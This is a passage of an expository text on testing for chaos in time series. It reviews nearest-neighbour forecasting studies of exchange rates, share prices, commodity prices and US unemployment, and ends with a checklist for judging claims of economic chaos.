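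Fitting one formula to the whole record can reduce the effect of measurement error, since the errors partly average out. Abarbanel describes a test with 1,100 values from a chaotic model of a laser, with added measurement errors of up to 14% of the signal's typical size. Estimates of λ from a single polynomial fitted to all the data were much less affected by the errors than estimates from separate local fits. But he warns that a model fitted to chaotic data can predict extremely accurately and still have only negative exponents, which gives λ the wrong sign.

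### Why a negative result is weak evidence

Nychka and colleagues applied their method to the Hudson's Bay Company's marten fur returns from 1820 to 1900 and found little evidence of low-dimensional chaos. The marten population may not have been chaotic. But the record of about 80 yearly values may also have been too short, trapping effort may have distorted the counts, or too many other species may have affected the martens.

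The best method in the 2022 survey of natural populations misses 29% of chaotic series and gives false alarms for 4% of non-chaotic ones, so a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. If a series is equally likely to be chaotic or not before the test, a positive result raises the probability of chaos to 0.71/(0.71 + 0.04), or 95%. A negative result lowers it only to 0.29/(0.29 + 0.96), or 23%.

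The absence of a clear exponential pattern in the Sugihara–May curve is even weaker evidence against chaos. Kennel and colleagues conclude that failing to observe exponential growth "cannot rule out deterministic chaos", because errors grow unevenly and soon level off.

An analyst can check how informative a negative result is by running the same test on simulated chaotic series with the length, measurement error and sampling interval of the real record. The simulated systems should be plausible models of the population or economy in question, because the detection rate depends on which ones are chosen. If the test detects chaos in only 30% of the simulated series and wrongly reports it in 5% of non-chaotic series, a negative result would lower a 50% chance of chaos only to 42%.

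## What nearest-neighbour forecasts found in economic and financial series

Economists began looking for chaos in their data in the mid-1980s because it offered a different explanation of booms and recessions. In the usual account, an economy tends towards steady growth, and outside shocks such as a jump in oil prices push it off course. In a chaotic economy, the rules by which firms invest and households save would produce irregular ups and downs without any shocks. In *Chaos and Nonlinear Forecastability in Economics and Finance*, LeBaron (1994) asks how much of the business cycle comes from outside shocks and how much from the structure of the economy. He also asks how much of the movement in financial prices comes from news and how much from traders reacting to one another.

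Chaos would also have practical value. Brooks (1998) explains in *Chaos in foreign exchange markets* that a confirmed case would rule out long-range forecasts but would make short-range forecasts, and perhaps some control, possible in principle. Barnett and Serletis (1998) write in *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos* that if asset prices were chaotic, profitable short-run trading rules would exist for anyone who knew how the prices arose.

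Theorists had already built market models that could behave chaotically. Brooks describes one in which some traders expect the exchange rate to return to the level that economic conditions justify, while others expect its recent patterns to continue. The exchange rate is chaotic for some settings of the model, but whether real markets match those settings has to be tested with data.

### What the first decade of tests found

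LeBaron concluded that researchers had found little or no evidence of chaos in any economic series, but a surprising amount of unexplained nonlinearity. Most macroeconomic series had only about 100 to 800 values, too few to reveal anything but very simple chaos. Most researchers compared their results with those from simulated random series, which LeBaron thinks reduced false claims.

There were two notable exceptions. In 1986 William Barnett and Ping Chen reported chaos in measures of the US money supply. Other economists called the claim premature in 1990, and Barnett's later work weakened it, although some unexplained nonlinearity remained. In 1991 Edgar Peters reported that the S&P 500 share index had an attractor with fewer than three dimensions. LeBaron was sceptical because Peters had used monthly data without convincing simulations to support the result.

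Much of the nonlinearity has explanations other than chaos. Unemployment, for example, rises faster in recessions than it falls in recoveries. In financial markets, the main cause is that large price movements tend to follow large movements in either direction. Suppose a share rises or falls by 2% with equal probability after a turbulent day, and by 0.5% after a calm one. Nobody can forecast the direction, so the best forecast of the change is always zero. But the size of the change is predictable, and a test for independence would detect this.

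Barnett and Serletis note that this pattern is compatible with an efficient market, one whose prices already reflect the available information. In the standard model, the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price. This restricts only the average price change, so the size of price movements can still depend on the past. A positive test for nonlinearity in share prices is therefore weak evidence that anyone can forecast them, let alone that they are chaotic.

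LeBaron found one pattern that did help a little with forecasting:

r(t) = f(recent volatility) × r(t−1) + shock,

where r is the return, or proportional price change, and f decreases as volatility rises. Each return therefore depends more on the previous one when the market has been quiet. This improved forecasts slightly, especially for weekly exchange rates. A neighbour forecast can pick up such a pattern, because calm stretches of the record resemble other calm stretches.

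Even long records did not reveal chaos. Brooks tested ten daily exchange rates against the pound from 1974 to 1994, with 5,191 values each. With 15 values in each delay vector, the estimated dimension was 4.8 for the Italian lira and 9.5 for its surrogate. For the Austrian schilling, the estimates were 8.6 and 10.1. Under the limit Eckmann and Ruelle proposed, estimates above about 7.4 are unreliable for a record of this length. The lower estimates for the real series indicate nonlinearity, but volatility could explain them, because runs of quiet days produce many nearly identical delay vectors.

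Brooks also estimated λ with neural networks and found no sign of chaos in any of the ten series. Chaos could still be present, because noise can make the estimate negative even for a chaotic system. The calculation took more than 50 hours of computing time per series, so it was impractical to repeat it often enough to find the margin of error.

### Commodity prices and the money supply

In *Forecasting Nonlinear Economic Time Series* (1995), Finkenstädt and Kuhbier adapted the method that Sugihara, Grenfell and May had used for British measles. They forecast commodity prices by fitting linear formulas to similar past patterns. Noise can make one method look better than another by luck, so they added a significance test that does not assume a particular distribution of errors. Their short-term forecasts were significantly better than those of the best linear model. Finkenstädt reports the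 same result for agricultural prices in *A Nearest Neighbor Approach to Forecast Nonlinear Time Series* (1995).

This is good evidence of nonlinearity, but storage is an obvious cause of it in commodity prices and does not require chaos. A poor harvest has little effect on the price when warehouses are full, because traders can sell from stock, but the same harvest can make the price rise sharply when they are empty. The price then responds nonlinearly to the weather, even though the weather itself is an outside shock.

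Jaditz and Sayers (1998), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Performance as a Test for Nonlinearity in Time Series*, asked whether the gain from neighbour forecasts was large enough to suggest chaos. They used the Divisia monetary aggregates, in which earlier studies had claimed to find chaos. These aggregates measure the money supply and give more weight to cash than to forms of money that are harder to spend. They forecast values outside the data used to fit their models and compared the errors with those of the best linear model. The improvement was too small to be consistent with a low-dimensional attractor.

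The size of the gain in forecast accuracy matters because low-dimensional chaos with little noise, such as the logistic map, should produce a very large gain. Jaditz and Sayers chose a method known to cope with some noise, so their result is also evidence against moderately noisy chaos. But if random shocks dominated the money supply, any chaotic part would improve forecasts only slightly, and this comparison could fail to detect it.

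### European exchange rates

Exchange-rate forecasts are usually compared with a forecast of no change. Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1983 that standard economic models did no better than this benchmark, and economists have found it hard to beat since. Several early studies of nearest-neighbour forecasts also found little or no improvement on it. *Nearest-Neighbour Predictions in Foreign Exchange Markets* (Fernández-Rodríguez, Sosvilla-Rivero and Andrada-Félix, 2002) lists four such studies from 1990 to 1992, alongside several more favourable ones, and calls the overall results inconclusive.

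The most detailed work by Fernández-Rodríguez, Sosvilla-Rivero and Andrada-Félix, *Exchange-rate forecasts with simultaneous nearest-neighbour methods* (1998), covers nine currencies in the European Monetary System, whose governments agreed to keep exchange rates within set bands. They used about 4,200 daily values for each currency against the German mark, from 1978 to 1994. They compared the latest six days with earlier six-day patterns, looking for dates on which several related currencies had all moved in similar ways. They then fitted a linear formula to the closest 2% of patterns to forecast one day ahead.

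They measured accuracy with Theil's U, the RMSE of the forecasts divided by the RMSE of forecasting no change. A value below 1 means the forecasts were more accurate than forecasting no change. The linear model in the table predicts each change from the previous one. The last column gives the average annual return, after trading costs, from buying or selling each currency based on the nearest-neighbour forecasts.

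| Currency | U, neighbours | U, linear | Right direction, neighbours | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch guilder | 0.811 | 0.878 | 69% | 2.2% |
| French franc | 0.908 | 0.952 | 67% | 11.8% |
| Danish crown | 0.939 | 0.954 | 67% | 15.7% |
| Italian lira | 0.973 | 0.981 | 57% | 21.0% |
| Belgian franc | 0.984 | 0.995 | 63% | −5.8% |
| Spanish peseta | 0.995 | 0.999 | 51% | −5.7% |
| Irish pound | 1.014 | 0.997 | 58% | −9.5% |
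| Portuguese escudo | 1.016 | 0.997 | 56% | −3.6% |
| Pound sterling | 1.022 | 0.999 | 48% | −13.3% |

Nearest-neighbour forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change for six currencies, but most of the gains were small. A linear model achieved much of the same improvement. For the guilder, the neighbour forecasts reduced the error by 18.9% and the linear model reduced it by 12.2%. In a formal test, the neighbour forecasts were significantly more accurate than the linear ones for three currencies and significantly less accurate for the pound.

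The guilder's result, the best of the nine, may not require complicated dynamics. If the true exchange rate were constant and each recorded value contained a small independent error, changes would tend to reverse. The linear model would then have a U of 0.87, and the best forecast from the last six values would have a U of 0.76. The guilder's figures, 0.88 and 0.81, are close to these. Trend-following rules also lost heavily on the guilder, as they would if most movements reversed.

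Central banks could produce real reversals by pushing the rate back towards its agreed level. Errors in the recorded rates would also produce apparent reversals, from which nobody could profit. LeBaron warns more generally that prices in a data set may not be prices at which anyone could have traded.

Fernández-Rodríguez, Sosvilla-Rivero and Andrada-Félix (1998), in *Assesing the economic value of nearest-neighbour exchange-rate forecasts*, report that trading on forecasts beat holding the currency in eight of nine cases after costs. In three of the eight, however, the most profitable forecasts were linear. The returns are also hard to interpret, because the published figures before and after costs differ by exactly 12.5 percentage points for every currency and trading rule. This equals a cost of 0.05% on each of 250 trading days, whether or not the rule required a trade, so the after-cost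 figures understate the profits from rules that traded less often.

None of these results is direct evidence for or against chaos, because the forecasts reached only one day ahead and so cannot show how skill changes or errors grow over longer horizons.

### Share prices

The evidence for shares is just as mixed. *Dancing with bulls and bears* (Fernández-Rodríguez, Sosvilla-Rivero and García-Artiles, 1999) applied nearest-neighbour forecasts to the Nikkei 225 index of Japanese shares from 1986 to 1997. The forecasts had larger errors than a forecast of no change but predicted the direction of movement better.

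These findings are compatible because a forecast can have the right sign but the wrong size. If the index rises by 0.5%, a forecast of a 2% rise is off by 1.5 points, while a forecast of no change is off by 0.5. A trader who acts only on direction would prefer the first forecast. Trading on the neighbour forecasts earned more than holding the shares over the whole period, but this comparison ignored trading costs.

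In *An Out-of-Sample Test for Nonlinearity in Financial Time Series*, Panagiotidis (2010) tested returns on the Athens stock exchange. Earlier researchers had found nonlinearity, but they judged their models on the same data they had used to fit them. Panagiotidis found that nearest-neighbour forecasts were no more accurate than those from a simple autoregression. The earlier results may have come from models that fitted chance patterns in the sample, or from patterns in volatility that do not help to forecast returns.

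Sosvilla-Rivero, who also worked on the currency and Nikkei studies, reports a more favourable result for the New York Stock Exchange. In every year from 1997 to 2002, a trading rule based on neighbour forecasts had higher returns after costs than either a linear rule or a risk-adjusted buy-and-hold strategy. Such a rule could be profitable without any chaos, by exploiting lasting differences between calm and turbulent markets.

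### The US unemployment rate

The largest improvement over standard models was in forecasts of US unemployment, a series that is not traded. Golan and Perloff (2002), in *Superior Forecasts of the U.S. Unemployment Rate Using a Nonparametric Method*, used a version of simplex projection in which they looked for neighbours surrounding the target. If the E+1 closest points did not enclose it, they replaced points one at a time until they found a set that did, or ran out of candidates. Their initial library covered 1948 to mid-1968, and they forecast quarterly unemployment from then until 1993, up to five quarters ahead.

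The table gives the mean squared errors, in squared percentage points. The linear model again predicts changes from previous changes. The professional forecasts are medians from a regular survey of economists, some of whom already knew one or two months of data for the first quarter they were forecasting.

| Quarters ahead | Neighbours, E = 4 | Linear model | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
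| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.29 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.86 | 1.00 |

In Golan and Perloff's forecasts of unemployment one quarter ahead, the linear model's error is four times that of the nearest-neighbour method. Professional forecasters do slightly better than the neighbour method only at four and five quarters ahead. With monthly data and E = 8, the neighbour method also beats a linear model up to ten months ahead. Golan and Perloff suggest that unemployment may be chaotic, and they take the exponential growth of the monthly errors as a sign of a positive λ.

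The quarterly errors do not support that reading. Exponential growth requires a constant factor, but these errors grow by factors of 5, 3.5, 2.1 and 1.5 from one horizon to the next. The linear model's errors also grow, by a factor of 23 between one and five quarters, because shocks accumulate over the forecast period.

The way Golan and Perloff chose E makes the improvement less certain. They picked the value with the lowest one-quarter error, 0.02, and reported that same error in the final comparison. They therefore appear to have chosen E using the same forecasts on which they judged the method. With E = 3 the error was 0.08, no better than the linear model's, and with E = 5 it was 0.05.

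The monthly results are even more sensitive to E. At one month ahead, Theil's U was 0.63 with E = 8 but 0.97 with E = 7, compared with 0.88 for the linear model. With E = 7, the neighbour forecasts did worse than the linear ones at all five reported horizons. It is hard to see why one more month of history should make so much difference. E = 8 was also best when Golan and Perloff drew the library from the whole record and left out points near each target, but this check includes many of the same forecasts, so it is not independent confirmation.

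The very low one-quarter error is hard to reconcile with a method that cannot forecast above the highest value in its library. US unemployment reached new postwar highs in two quarters of 1975 and three of 1982, exceeding the previous record by about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points each time. Even if the library grew every quarter, those five unavoidable errors would add about 0.02 to the mean squared error of 101 forecasts. For the overall error to be so low, the other 96 forecasts would have to be almost perfect. In a separate comparison, Golan and Perloff report that their forecasts were too low from 1982 to 1984.

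### Why good short-range forecasts of prices are unlikely

LeBaron argues that even unlimited data might not reveal chaos in market prices. To measure λ from how quickly forecast skill declines, an analyst needs accurate forecasts at the shortest horizon. But traders would use such forecasts to make money. If everyone knew that a currency would rise next week, they would buy it now, and the price would rise immediately. Competition between traders should therefore remove the predictability that the test depends on.

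LeBaron uses the weekly exchange rate between the pound and the dollar from 1974 to 1992 to show how much a trader could earn from accurate forecasts. Someone who knew only whether the pound would rise or fall each week would have earned about 1% a week, or 68% a year with compounding. A very high trading cost of 0.5% a week would still leave about 30% a year. Yet knowing the direction of each change would hardly be enough to demonstrate chaos, and a reliable estimate of a positive λ would probably require even better forecasts.

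A rough calculation shows what less accurate forecasts would be worth. If forecasts and price changes both follow normal distributions, a trader who acts on the predicted direction earns on average

return per week = ρ × average size of the weekly change.

With an average change of 1%, this gives the following returns before costs.

| Skill one week ahead (ρ) | Weeks with the right direction | Return per year |
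|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 59% |

A forecasting skill of 0.1 could plausibly persist in a market. It would earn 0.1% a week, and LeBaron puts the actual cost of a trade below that. With about 965 weekly values, chance produces correlations of around 0.03, so an analyst could detect a skill of 0.1 fairly easily. But a drop from 0.10 to 0.05 at the next horizon would be about the same size as the combined sampling error of the two figures.

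More data would reduce the sampling error but would not solve the main problem. At a skill of 0.1, the mean squared error of the best forecast is already 99% of the variance of the series. The error can hardly grow any further, so its growth cannot be used to estimate λ. This is why LeBaron sees a wide gap between forecasting a market well enough to profit and identifying chaos in it. An investor can profit from an edge on many small bets, but identifying chaos requires forecasts that start out nearly right.

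### Where LeBaron's argument does not apply

The argument holds only if people can trade on a forecast and want to profit from it. Central banks in the European Monetary System bought and sold currencies to keep exchange rates within their bands, and other traders could sometimes profit at their expense. Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the returns on their forecasts, along with fashions among investors and compensation for risk. Barnett and Serletis report that economists had come to accept that returns can be somewhat predictable in an efficient market.

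Storage also affects how predictable prices are. If wheat will clearly cost more next month, a merchant can buy it now and store it, which raises today's price. Fresh food and electricity are expensive to store, so their prices can follow patterns that everyone knows about. This may be why some of the predictability in commodity prices persists.

The argument applies only to prices. A trader who correctly forecasts next quarter's output or unemployment still may not know which asset to buy, and firms and governments that react to the forecast may not remove the pattern. The lack of evidence for chaos in these series has more to do with short records and changing economies. Trading volume and price volatility are also easier to forecast than returns, though investors can bet on volatility through options, whose value depends on it.

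LeBaron therefore examined volume and volatility together, using daily data from the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 1988. A linear formula for the whole period predicted the logarithms of both from their values on the previous day. Under this formula, the squared distance between two nearby states shrinks each day to at most 0.87 times its previous value. LeBaron then fitted separate formulas for days with high and low volume and high and low volatility.

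| State of the market | Largest factor by which squared distance can change |
|---|---|
| Low volume, low volatility | 3.85 |
| Low volume, high volatility | 2.37 |
| High volume, either level of volatility | below 1 |

Small differences can grow when trading is light. LeBaron does not regard this as chaos, because the system as a whole appears stable. He suggests that random shocks keep pushing the market through these sensitive states.

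Even the local growth depends on how one measures distance. In the low-volume states, a small difference in log volume produces a larger difference in log volatility, which counts as growth if one unit of each is treated as equal. But the standard errors of LeBaron's estimates imply that log volatility varies about ten times as much as log volume. If each is measured in its own standard deviations, differences shrink in all four states. On either scale the growth is temporary, because repeatedly applying the formula for low volume and low volatility eventually shrinks any difference.

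LeBaron's argument also concerns only what researchers can detect. Prices could still follow a deterministic rule with too many variables for anyone to use it in forecasting.

### Falling skill as a check before causal analysis

Some recent economic research uses the skill curve to test whether one series influences another, a method called convergent cross mapping. An analyst uses the delay vectors of one series to estimate the values of a second series at the same times. If the estimates improve as the library grows, the analyst concludes that the second series influences the first. The method can mislead if the system is purely linear, so researchers often check for nonlinearity first.

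*The causal nexus between energy consumption, carbon emissions and economic growth*, a 2019 study of China, India and the G7 countries, tested for nonlinearity by looking for a fall in forecast skill. Skill fell clearly for all three variables in France and Germany, which the researchers took as confirmation.

But skill also decreases for a linear autoregression, so such series pass the check that should exclude them. This matters because slowly changing series often appear related by chance. If two unrelated autoregressions each have values equal to 0.9 times the previous one plus a shock, the typical correlation between them over 50 years is about 0.4, positive or negative. That is roughly what one would expect from only five or six independent observations. Energy use and national income also change slowly, so an analyst could easily mistake a shared trend for a causal link.

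A falling skill curve does not establish whether a series is chaotic. Running an S-map on both the real series and surrogates is a more suitable check, and some of the energy and income series might pass it.

*Transformers Beyond Order* (2025) proposes a system for forecasting short-term market sentiment from opening, high, low and closing prices. The paper calculates Lyapunov exponents for a transformed version of the prices and treats a positive value as validating its assumption of chaos. This is weak evidence, because Kaashoek and van Dijk obtained positive estimates from white noise, and transforming the prices, for example by smoothing them, can also create patterns.

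*Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026), a survey of forecasts of electricity demand, wind and solar power, and electricity prices, says that the Lyapunov exponent λ limits the forecast horizon. It also says that neighbour-type methods can outperform linear ones in the short term if the series comes from a low-dimensional chaotic attractor. Better forecasts alone do not show that this condition holds. Electricity demand has strong daily and weekly cycles, so a neighbour method can forecast better simply by matching one Monday morning with another. The linear model in the comparison should therefore include those cycles too.

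### Questions to ask about a claim of economic chaos

1. Did the researchers difference, smooth or seasonally adjust the series, and does the result also hold without those changes?
2. Did they choose E, τ and the number of neighbours on data that they did not use to score the forecasts?
3. Do the forecasts beat both a forecast of no change and a good linear model, including any seasonal cycle?
4. Do they cover several horizons, and is skill at the shortest one high enough to leave room for errors to grow?
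5. Does the result differ from those for random series with the same autocorrelation, and for random series with similar calm and turbulent periods?
6. Does the estimate of λ allow for random shocks, and is it clearly above zero once its margin of error is included?
7. Does the result hold in another period, despite changes in policy or in how officials collect the data?
8. If the series is a market price, why have traders not already exploited the pattern?
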